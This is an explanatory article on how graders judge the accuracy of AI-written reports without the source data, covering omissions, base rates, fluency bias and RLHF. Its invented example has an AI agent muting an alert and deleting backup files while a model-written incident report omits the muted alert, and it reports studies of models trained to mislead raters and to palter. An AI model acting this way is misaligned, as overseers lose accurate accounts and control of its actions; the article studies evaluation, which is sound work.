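# Judging the Accuracy of AI-Written Reports Without the Source Data

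## What a grader can know from the report alone

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read thousands of pages of logs, transcripts or documents and turn them into a report. Analysts use these models on company filings, doctors on patient charts, and AI developers and auditors on records of what an AI system did during a test or an incident. People commission the reports because they don't have time to read the underlying material, called the source data. The grader, who judges the report and may be a person or a second model, often has only the report to work from. This section covers how much a grader can establish without the source data.

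Checking is slow even with full access. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied the long reports that models write after searching the scientific literature. They note in *DeepFact* that one report may contain hundreds of claims and that a single claim can take hours to verify.

An invented case will serve as the example. An AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, was converting a company's database overnight when something went wrong. A second model read the agent's log and wrote an incident report containing 400 checkable claims. Neither the company nor the report exists. One paragraph of it runs:

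> At 02:14 the agent's database migration failed because the disk was full. The agent retried the migration three times before it deleted anything. It then removed 212 files from the backup folder to free space, and the migration completed at 02:31. The company lost no customer records.

### One text, two logs

Below are two logs of that night, also invented. They differ in three lines.

| Time | Log A | Log B |
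|---|---|---|
| 02:13 | Agent mutes the disk-space alert | Agent mutes the disk-space alert |
| 02:14 | Migration fails, disk full | Migration fails, disk full |
| 02:15 | Retry 1 fails | (no entry) |
| 02:17 | Retry 2 fails | (no entry) |
| 02:19 | Retry 3 fails | (no entry) |
| 02:20 | Agent deletes 212 backup files | Agent deletes 212 backup files |
| 02:22 | Migration starts again | Migration starts again |
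| 02:31 | Migration completes | Migration completes |
| 02:32 | Record check: 0 missing | Record check: 0 missing |

If Log A is the real one, the paragraph's second sentence is true, and the agent tried the harmless remedy before the drastic one. The sentence is false if Log B is real, because the agent then went straight for the backups. This difference matters in judging whether the agent behaved recklessly. But the report is identical in both cases, so a grader who has only the report must give the same verdict in both and will be wrong in one, however carefully they read it.

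Researchers in automated fact-checking have deliberately built datasets in which a claim can't be judged without its evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) started with FEVER, a large set of claims that crowd workers wrote and paired with evidence. They took a claim such as "Tim Roth is an English actor", kept the passage that supports it, and wrote a second passage in which he is American. Because every claim is true against one passage and false against another, a judge who sees only the claim can do no better than chance. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) describes a larger dataset with contrasting evidence, on which a classifier that saw only the claims scored 50%, the same as answering "supported" every time.

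On the original FEVER data, though, a model that never saw the evidence got 61.7% right by picking up on wording, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same one of the three labels. Crowd workers often made false claims by negating true ones, and 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training data were in claims that the evidence refuted. So text does contain clues, meaning features that are more common in false claims than in true ones. But this clue came from the habits of one group of writers. When Schuster and colleagues removed the advantage these giveaway phrases gave, the accuracy of even the best system that read the evidence fell from 81.8% to 58.7%.

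The same clue can also mean different things in reports by different authors. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, had people mark errors in summaries of basketball games. Statements that the annotators could not check, such as claims about a player's ambitions, were almost always false when written by one of the older neural systems in the study. Human reporters wrote about three times as many uncheckable statements and had first-hand knowledge to draw on, so a grader who had learned from the machine texts to distrust such statements would have misjudged the reporters.

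Someone therefore has to learn the clues from cases where the truth is known. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this with a proof that, within its formal model, a detector trained only on correct statements generally cannot learn to spot false ones, but can if it is also trained on labelled false examples.

### Claims, accuracy, faithfulness, omission and fluency

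A claim is one statement in the report that could be true or false on its own. The invented paragraph has eight: the time of the failure, its cause, the three retries before any deletion, the number of files, the folder, the motive, the time of completion and the absence of lost records. Splitting a text this way takes some care with hedges. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* against treating "X is likely true" as the same claim as "X is true". A grader who dropped "probably" from "the disk was probably full" would be checking a stronger claim than the one written.

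A claim is accurate if it matches what happened, and faithful if it matches the source data. "The migration completed at 02:31" is accurate if the migration did complete then, and faithful because both logs have that line. Accuracy and faithfulness usually coincide, which is why people confuse them.

A sentence can be faithful to its source and still be false. The last sentence of the paragraph, "The company lost no customer records", is faithful because the log has a record check with 0 missing. But if the check compared the database with a copy that had already lost the same records, the log would be wrong and the report would repeat its error. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for model-written summaries, gives an example of a true but unfaithful summary, which calls water odorless when the original passage states that water has a smell.

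The standard a grader should apply depends on the job. Liu and colleagues argue that a claim is true, false or unknown only relative to a stated reference, which may be a document, a log or the real world. In their example, a model has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, answers that he is fictional and has none. That answer would be an error in a test of summarization but not in a test of general knowledge. Thomson and colleagues judged their basketball texts by real-world accuracy, partly because a useful summary draws inferences that the data make likely but don't prove. Huang and colleagues point out that a source that supports a claim may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Faithfulness to the source and real-world accuracy both matter for an incident report, and a verdict is hard to act on if the grader doesn't say which standard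 they used.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) distinguishes unfaithful claims that contradict the source from those that add to it. The sentence about the retries contradicts Log B. The phrase "to free space" is closer to an addition, because neither log records why the agent deleted the files. It is a sensible inference and quite possibly correct.

An omission is an important fact in the source data that the report leaves out. In this example, the omission is the muted alert at 02:13, a minute before the failure. Every sentence of the paragraph matches Log A, but the paragraph still gives a far more favorable impression of the agent than the log would.

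Fluency is how smoothly and clearly a text reads. The invented paragraph is fluent, and it would be just as fluent with 221 files instead of 212. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a set of test questions for language models, defines fluency as ease of reading and instructs raters to score it without considering whether the content is accurate. Raters find this hard, and the next section covers how much good writing sways them.

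### Five levels of access

Graders are not always confined to the text. The table sets out five levels of access, each adding to the one above it.

| Access level | Errors that come within reach | In the invented report |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Contradictions, wrong sums, impossible statements | A "27-minute" outage from 02:14 to 02:31 |
| Public records | False claims about the outside world, references that do not exist | A wrong release date for the database software |
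| The author model | Claims for which the model can cite no support, or on which its answers change | The motive "to free space" |
| A sample of the data | Unfaithful claims and omissions inside the sample, and a rough error rate for the rest | The retries, if the sample covers 02:14 to 02:20 |
| All the data | Unfaithful claims and omissions anywhere in the report | The muted alert |

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for documenting rating studies, distinguishes the quality of an output "in its own right" from its quality relative to the input. A grader who has only the report can judge the first kind, which includes internal consistency. But a contradiction between two sentences proves only that at least one of them is wrong, and a report with no contradictions can still be entirely wrong.

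A grader can check a report's claims about public subjects against public records, but these records quickly become less useful as the subjects become more obscure. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes an encyclopedia written by language models and an audit of 20,092 of its claims against Wikipedia and other web sources. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that the audit could confirm fell from 94% to 56%. The share it found false stayed under 2%, while the share it could not settle either way grew. A private server log is more obscure than any of those subjects, so a search would return nothing for most of the 400 claims, and a grader should not count that for or against the report.

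A grader with access to the author model, the model that wrote the report, can ask it which log lines support the sentence about the retries. But a model that misread the log once may misread it the same way again, so its answer is evidence about what happened that night only if someone can compare the quoted lines with the log.

A sample of the data is the first level that removes the two-log problem, at least for the claims the sample covers. Full data removes it for the whole report, but checking takes hours, and people still miss errors. In the study by Thomson and colleagues, annotators who had the game statistics each found between 82% and 87% of the known errors, and any two of them together found over 95%. Even the full log would not expose the faulty record check, because finding that fault requires examining the database.

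### Why omissions are the hardest errors to see

A grader can identify and question a false claim because it appears in the report. An omitted fact, however, "leaves no output span to verify", as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a study of hospital summaries, explains that a checker must instead read the patient's record, decide which facts in it matter, and then look for them in the summary. A grader who has only the summary can't do this.

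The second of those steps requires judgement, because a summary is meant to leave things out. Thomson and colleagues note that a 300-word text cannot include 1,000 data points, and they do not count omissions as accuracy errors. That rule makes sense for basketball but would be a poor one for an incident report, where the choice of facts can determine who is blamed.

Reviewers who do have the source records find many omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians on 147 model-written chart summaries. The physicians reported missing information 46 times and invented or erroneous information 5 times. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, which was in one of the notes the model had summarised. The tool used the March 2023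 version of GPT-4 and could take in only a few notes at a time, so the counts are weak evidence about current models. But a much newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also left out information when Lin and colleagues had it summarise 25 hospital stays. Their detector found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed as clinically meaningful.

A grader without the data can still notice that something she expected is missing. If the incident report never mentions whether anyone alerted the on-call engineer, an experienced reader will ask. But she won't ask about a muted alert unless she already suspects one, and the most damaging omissions tend to be of facts no outsider would think to look for.

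Sometimes a report even says that information was not disclosed when the source contains it. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a memo on the retailer Home Depot that stated in three places that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth. The earnings release, which the model had access to, gave the figure as 0.8%. To someone reading only the memo, the false statement looks like careful reporting.

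### The same sign at 2% and at 30%

Clues remain, then, and their worth depends on how many claims are wrong to begin with. Statisticians call this the base rate. Take some suspicious sign in the invented report, say an exact figure with no indication of where it came from, and assume that it appears on half of all false claims and a tenth of all true ones. In the usual terms the sign has a sensitivity of 50% (the share of false claims it flags) and a specificity of 90% (the share of true claims it passes). With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *t*, the chance that a flagged claim is false is

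*b s* / (*b s* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *t*)).

For the 400 claims this gives:

| | 2% of claims wrong | 30% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 8 | 120 |
| False claims with the sign | 4 | 60 |
| True claims with the sign | 39 | 28 |
| Chance that a claim with the sign is false | 9% | 68% |
| Chance that a claim without it is false | 1% | 19% |

The sign is five times as common on false claims as on true ones in both columns. A grader who rejects every flagged claim will be right about one time in ten in the good report (first column) and two times in three in the bad one (second column). An unflagged claim in the bad report is twice as likely to be false as a flagged claim in the good one.

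A grader can't tell from the text alone which base rate of errors applies to a report, and published rates vary too widely to settle the question. Luo and colleagues checked 77,272 claims in 1,440 investment memos against the filings the models had used and found direct contradictions in 1.2% to 1.8% of them, depending on the model. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), the expert reviews used as the reference supported only about 61% of the facts from one research agent, though an unsupported fact may still be true. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that spread comes from differing definitions of an error. A grader who uses a published base rate needs to take it from a study that examined the same kind of report and counted errors the way she does.

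Real checks show the same arithmetic. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether models overstate how closely earlier papers match a new research question. Three of the systems wrongly described 18% to 24% of less closely related papers as near matches, and as truly close papers became scarcer, these errors made up a growing share of the near matches the systems claimed. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted. Claims that a second model had disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, against 2.2% for claims picked at random. A dispute from the second model is therefore a very useful warning, but nearly three quarters of the disputed claims were correct, and the comparison rests on only five errors in all. One of those errors was a heart-rate threshold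 of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170, which no reader could have caught from the wording.

A long report is also likely to contain an error even when its error rate is low. If 2% of claims are wrong and the errors fall independently, the chance that a report of 400 claims contains none is 0.98 to the power of 400, or about 0.03%. The grader can be almost certain that the report contains a false claim without knowing which one it is. The memos in the study by Luo and colleagues were much shorter, at roughly 50 to 60 claims each, and 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. Human reviewers confirmed 94% of a sample of the contradictions, but the true figures may be higher because some contradictions may have been missed among the accepted claims, and the preprint leaves the results of its audit of those claims blank.

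Errors also cluster within reports. If the errors of Codex, the OpenAI agent in that study, had been independent, about two thirds of its memos would have contained at least one contradicted claim. The actual share was 37%, and those memos averaged three contradicted claims each. The other three agents' errors clustered much less. Where clustering is strong, one proven error, even a wrong sum that anyone can find from the text, is a reason to trust the rest of that report less.

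## How good writing changes judgements of accuracy

A grader without the source data forms an impression of a report partly from how easily it reads. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and readers often take it as a sign that a statement is true. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), a study of how readers judge model-written text, attributes this finding to Reber and Schwarz (1999), among others, and links it to the "illusion of truth" that Hasher and colleagues described in 1977. On this account, readers are less alert to falsehoods when a text is easy to read.

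Model-written text has an advantage because people often find it easier to read than human-written text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants read pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a model, and found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs. They also tended to assume the more readable text was by the person. If a company had an engineer's account of an incident and a model's, the model's would probably be easier to read, even if it was less accurate.

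### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran the best-known early test of how style affects accuracy ratings. They had five language models of that year summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and used hidden instructions to vary the style. They told the models to be either cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar, or authoritative and persuasive. To vary complexity, they told the models to write either for a child, in short words, or like an expert, in technical terms. They gave no style instruction for a fifth set of answers.

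Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, then judged 1,500 answers. One group scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked whether each answer contained specific errors, including factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the request). A third group rated assertiveness and complexity, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked. The three researchers carefully marked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers that the crowdworkers and the researchers (the "experts") marked as containing each kind of error.

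| Style instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, experts | Inconsistency, crowd | Inconsistency, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowdworkers underreported factual errors in every style, by about 5 percentage points for cautious answers and 22 for assertive ones. Even if every answer they flagged was wrong, they found at most 57% of the faulty cautious answers, 21% of the faulty answers with no style instruction, and 9% of the faulty assertive ones.

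The instructions told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, and for the news summaries the original article was on the screen. But they earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and their median pay of just over £13 an hour implies that they spent a little under three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. So the experiment shows what hurried people do when checking is possible but tedious. A grader without the source data can't check most claims, and has even less evidence to weigh against a confident tone.

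The expert figures are less reliable than the crowd's. The experts knew the hypothesis, and they describe their own labels as not strictly unbiased. Their percentages are also consistent with samples of about 60 answers per style, less some refusals, so the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% is 14 faulty answers against 6. Besides differing in tone, the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong, and their hedged claims are harder to refute. The direction of the crowd's bias is still fairly convincing, because the crowd reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the assertive ones, while the experts found the reverse.

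### How one impression spreads across ratings

Raters also struggle to judge different qualities separately. Their general impression of a person or text tends to pull all their ratings in the same direction, which psychologists call the halo effect.

Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect in an earlier experiment in the same paper, where they mixed normal answers with answers the same model had written to different requests. Being off topic doesn't make an answer's facts wrong, and the instructions told annotators to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators correctly marked the mismatched answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions than the normal answers. Ratings for repetition and formatting did not suffer. The researchers suspect that annotators who form a bad first impression of an answer then expect it to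 contain errors.

In that experiment, a bad impression lowered the accuracy ratings. Clear headings and a tidy timeline could have the opposite effect in an incident report, leading readers to rate it as more accurate even though no one has checked the facts.

An overall score makes the problem even harder to see. The researchers estimated that, of all the error types, refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. In the style experiment, quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and with complexity (0.53). Separate rating scales do help, because annotators who had checked for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. But the off-topic answers show that ratings on one scale can still affect ratings on another.

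### Leniency and lost discrimination

If a grader misses more errors in polished text, she may be more reluctant to flag anything or less able to tell false claims from true ones. Signal detection theory, a statistical model of how people decide under uncertainty, measures these two effects separately.

In this model each claim gives the grader some amount of suspicion, and she flags the claim if her suspicion passes a threshold. False claims arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. Let *H* be the share of false claims she flags and *F* the share of true claims she flags. The standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets them out, are

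*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The first quantity, *d′*, is the distance between the average suspicion for false claims and for true ones, measured in units of their spread. It is 0 for a grader who is guessing. The second, *c*, is where she puts her threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages, and a higher value means she is more lenient towards the report. Many papers call *d′* "sensitivity", which invites confusion with the share of false claims flagged, so the word for it here is discrimination.

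The next table shows how this would apply to the invented incident report if 120 of its 400 claims were false. The flagging rates are made up for illustration.

| | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | *d′* | *c* | False claims missed | True claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 | 36 | 56 |
| Polished text, more lenient grader | 50% | 9% | 1.34 | 0.67 | 60 | 25 |
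| Polished text, less discriminating grader | 54% | 34% | 0.51 | 0.16 | 55 | 95 |

Polish barely changes how well the lenient grader tells true claims from false ones, but it raises her threshold for calling a claim false. She misses 60 false claims instead of 36 and wrongly flags 25 true ones instead of 56, so her wrong verdicts fall from 92 to 85. If she were scored only on her share of correct verdicts, polish would seem to have made her slightly better. Leniency can be an advantage when few claims are false. If only 2% of the 400 claims were false, she would miss 4 errors instead of 2 or 3, but wrongly flag 35 true claims instead of 78.

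The less discriminating grader misses about as many false claims as the lenient one, so a count of missed errors would not distinguish the two cases. But she gives 150 wrong verdicts in total, and her flags are much less reliable. Telling graders to flag more claims is an easy way to correct leniency. It doesn't help a grader who can't tell true claims from false ones, because she just rejects more true ones. She needs more information to tell them apart.

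The results of Hosking and colleagues are consistent with leniency, since crowdworkers flagged fewer assertive answers overall. But the published rates don't show which of the flagged answers were wrong, so nobody can calculate *H* and *F* or rule out that discrimination also fell.

### Later tests

Later studies test parts of the same question with newer models. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gives cleaner evidence on tone because it varied only the wording of the same chains of reasoning, some of which had planted errors. A confident tone cut the odds of noticing an error by about 39%, so a participant who would otherwise notice half the errors would notice about 38% of them. The effect was strongest for errors of omission. Participants' agreement with the conclusions and their stated trust hardly changed, so asking graders whether a confident report had persuaded them would probably not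 reveal the effect.

In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, 81 participants rated fluent false texts at 6.28 on average and true texts at 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a sample this size, the result doesn't rule out a small ability to tell them apart. It also doesn't show that fluency caused the similar ratings, which would require a comparison with the same falsehoods written clumsily.

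Conversation can raise confidence quickly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered survey questions and then discussed some of them with an AI assistant, for a little over a minute on average. In the final round of conversations, on questions where participants had started out unsure, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 50% to 47%. The researchers had told the assistant to argue for a wrong answer in some of these conversations, so accuracy was unlikely to rise much. Because the assistant could also answer objections, which a written report can't do, the result probably applies best to a grader who questions the author model about its report.

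*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed of the newer studies, measured whether a model's written explanation helps a rater decide if its answer is right. Raters first judged the answer alone and then, in a separate condition, the answer with its explanation. The study divided the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether the verdict on the answer alone had been correct. The score is the share of correct verdicts with the explanation, averaged over the four groups, so a rater can't do well by accepting everything a mostly accurate model writes. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

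The researchers followed two small open models through successive stages of training. Accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems rose by up to 56 percentage points, while the score for explanations barely moved. The preference training stage, which teaches a model to write the answers that people or other judges prefer, made errors harder to catch for one of the models, Tulu 3.1. When raters had been fooled by a wrong arithmetic answer shown alone, they caught the error with the explanation 71.7% of the time before this stage and 60.2% after it. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest explanation scores.

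Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all explanations more fluent and so removes cues that used to reveal errors. Another possible reason is that a better model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors are on harder questions and would be difficult to spot in any prose. Splitting the items by how the rater judged the answer without its explanation corrects for some of this, but perhaps not all.

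Their restyling experiment avoids the problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing only how the explanation reads. A model rewrote each explanation as numbered steps, in a formal style or in simpler language. All three rewrites lowered the score on grade-school arithmetic for every model, by up to 0.08. On competition mathematics and general knowledge, the effects were small or mixed, and some were slightly positive. If polish alone concealed errors, the rewrites should have lowered scores on all of these tasks. Adding information worked better than restyling. Scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model checked the individual claims in answers to factual questions and the rewritten explanation noted the doubtful ones.

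Most of the raters were small language models, which have their own biases about style. In the human check, 19 students judged answers to 40 competition problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. That difference is too small to show that the explanations hurt accuracy, but they clearly didn't help much.

### Training on human approval

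Raters' habits also affect the models, because developers train models on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The main model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters mistake confidence for accuracy, this process rewards the main model for sounding confident.

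*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the consequences on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but it was about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), too long to read in full in that time. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

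The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, chosen to imitate the simple checks the students tended to write.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programming |
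|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs that raters approved (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed after RLHF. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reuses the results, reports a change of −1.8 for the general reward. The raters didn't spend less time on the task either. They used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after RLHF, and their time on the programs rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds.

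These numbers also show that the raters became both more lenient and worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, because they accepted more wrong outputs without becoming less likely to reject right ones. A rater errs by accepting a wrong program or by rejecting a right one. Extra leniency alone would have increased the first kind of error and reduced the second, so the overall error rate would have risen by less than the approval rate. For programs, approvals rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4. Since correctness barely changed, almost all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. The same is true of the story questions with the general reward. With the task-specific reward, approvals of right answers fell by roughly five points.

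Polished writing explains only some of this. On the story questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. But the trained model's programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One of its wrong programs passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its tidy layout made the fault easy to find. Clear writing can help graders who are able to check the reasoning themselves.

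*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, seriously challenges the study. They found in the original code that the reward models never received the stories. The training software also cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model could therefore still learn to sound right, but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version with a newer model, the full story and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they hid the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

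In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique, the original researchers replied that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they had hidden the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The critics answer that the original paper should have mentioned this. They accept that the underlying risk is plausible but think the effect is much inflated. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, whose inputs were cut less severely.

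The critique makes the study much weaker evidence of how commercial chatbots behave after ordinary training, but the raters still misjudged the outputs they saw. The flaw also makes the study more relevant to graders without the source data. The reward model scored arguments about a story without access to the story, just as a person might grade an incident report without the log. Training against its scores produced a model that was more convincing but no more accurate.

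*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test based on an online marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). Paltering, such as leaving the muted alert out of the invented report, is the hardest of these to catch in an incident report.

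### When style is evidence

It can still be reasonable to pay attention to style, which was related to accuracy in Hosking and colleagues' data. Their experts marked factual errors in 18.6% of the complex answers and 25.0% of the simple ones, and inconsistencies in 10.2% and 16.7%. A slight preference for technical language would therefore have favored the answers with fewer errors. The crowdworkers barely used this cue, marking factual errors in 4.4% of the complex answers and 5.1% of the simple ones.

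With about 60 answers per style, however, the factual figures amount to 11 faulty answers against 15, a difference that could easily be chance. If the difference is real, it may be specific to this experiment. A model told to write for a child has to simplify, and simplifying can make a correct statement incorrect. We could then infer little about two reports whose writers had each chosen their own style.

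Style is good evidence of accuracy when something links the two. One link is effort. Polished prose used to take education and editing, as *Beyond "Made with AI"* points out, and a writer or publisher who put that much work into the wording had probably put some into the facts. With language models, polished prose takes almost no effort. Style and accuracy can also have a common cause, as when a writer understands the system well enough to describe it both clearly and correctly. This can hold for models too, if weak ones write badly and also make more mistakes, but style is less useful as evidence when all the models in use write well.

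Training a model on raters' approval weakens the link between good writing and accuracy by changing style directly. Suppose that 30% of a model's reports contain a serious error, and that before training 80% of the sound reports and 40% of the faulty ones are well written. A well-written report then has an 18% chance of being faulty and a badly written one a 56% chance, so style is a useful guide. Now suppose that raters reward good writing, and that after training 99% of the sound reports and 98% of the faulty ones are well written. The chance that a well-written report is faulty is now 29.8%, almost the same as for any report. Bad writing is still a slight warning, but only about one report in 75 is badly written. The error rate hasn't changed, but style is no longer a useful guide because almost all the reports are well written.

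Some evidence suggests that style does converge in this way. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave the same human-written openings to models before and after post-training, the later stages of training that include RLHF. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 9.2% of the continuations from the earlier versions and 98.5% of those from the later ones. Detectors pick up recognisable habits of style, which are not quite the same as polish, but the shift suggests that post-trained models share a style whatever the subject.

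Zhu and colleagues tested whether hedging could help raters judge accuracy. They rewrote only the explanations in which a model had the least confidence, so that these sounded uncertain. Raters' scores usually improved by less than 0.02, and hedging every explanation worked about as well. The models' confidence was too poor a guide to which answers were wrong for the hedges to help much.

Training may inflate confidence more in some models than in others. Hosking and colleagues found that answers from Cohere's Command 52B were less assertive than answers with similar quality scores from Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF. They treat this as preliminary because the two models differ in other ways. But it does mean graders have to measure the link between style and accuracy separately for each model. A grader who finds that one model's vague passages tend to be the wrong ones can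 use that pattern until the developer retrains the model. The pattern can fail sooner if the person who commissioned the report generated several drafts and passed on the one that read best.

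## Setting up the rating

A rating procedure can stop graders from guessing and limit how much the writing sways them, though it can't supply the missing data. Whoever runs the rating first decides what the graders may consult, then splits the report into claims and marks which ones that material could settle. After these steps, graders rate accuracy separately from writing. They may answer "cannot tell", and they record their confidence and a reason for each verdict.

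The materials graders can consult should be settled first because they determine what a verdict means. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had annotators check each claim in model-written biographies against English Wikipedia. The researchers later reviewed 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported and found that three of the marks were mistakes. One claim placed a man named Zamfir Arbore on the staff of *Românul*. Wikipedia mentions this on the page for *Românul* but not on Arbore's own page, so an annotator who read only his page would reject a true claim. The instructions therefore need to specify the materials, how far into them graders should look, and whether the standard is accuracy or faithfulness.

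### Splitting the report into claims

People who give one verdict on a whole text tend to pass it if most of it is right. Many test sets for summaries assume a stricter rule, that one unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators follow that rule. They had five language models score every sentence, then compared the human verdicts with each summary's lowest sentence score (the strict rule) and with its average. The human verdicts were closer to the average for all five models on two of the four test sets, and for three of the five models on the other two. A reviewer then checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and found 61 of them unfaithful. The annotators had the source documents, so missing data can't explain these errors.

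The paragraph quoted from the invented incident report contains eight claims in four sentences. A grader with only the text could check none of them. The table lists each claim, with words added in square brackets so that it can stand alone, and shows whether she could check it with part or all of the log.

| Claim | Log from 02:14 to 02:20 | Whole log |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent's database migration failed at 02:14. | Yes | Yes |
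| 2. The migration failed [at 02:14] because the disk was full. | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The agent retried the migration three times before it deleted anything. | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The agent removed 212 files [after the migration failed]. | Yes | Yes |
| 5. The files [that the agent removed] were in the backup folder. | Yes | Yes |
| 6. The agent removed the files to free space. | No | No |
| 7. The migration completed at 02:31. | No | Yes |
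| 8. The company lost no customer records [in the migration]. | No | For faithfulness only |

The brackets show the grader which words someone inferred from the surrounding text, since these are less reliable than the report's own. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced this convention and sets three requirements for a good split. Each claim must follow from the text, the claims together must cover everything checkable in it, and each must keep any context that would change the verdict.

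Their example of lost context is a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views. Someone might shorten this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker who found Smith opposing regulation in healthcare could then reject the claim, though the original sentence was true. Claim 8 would have the same weakness without the words in brackets, because a grader who learned that the company had lost records in an earlier incident might mark it false.

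Claim 3 is the easiest to distort by splitting. Someone who wanted the smallest possible units might split it into "the agent retried the migration three times" and "the agent deleted files". If a third log showed the agent deleting the backups at 02:15 and then retrying three times, both small claims would match that log, but the original sentence would be false because it has the order wrong.

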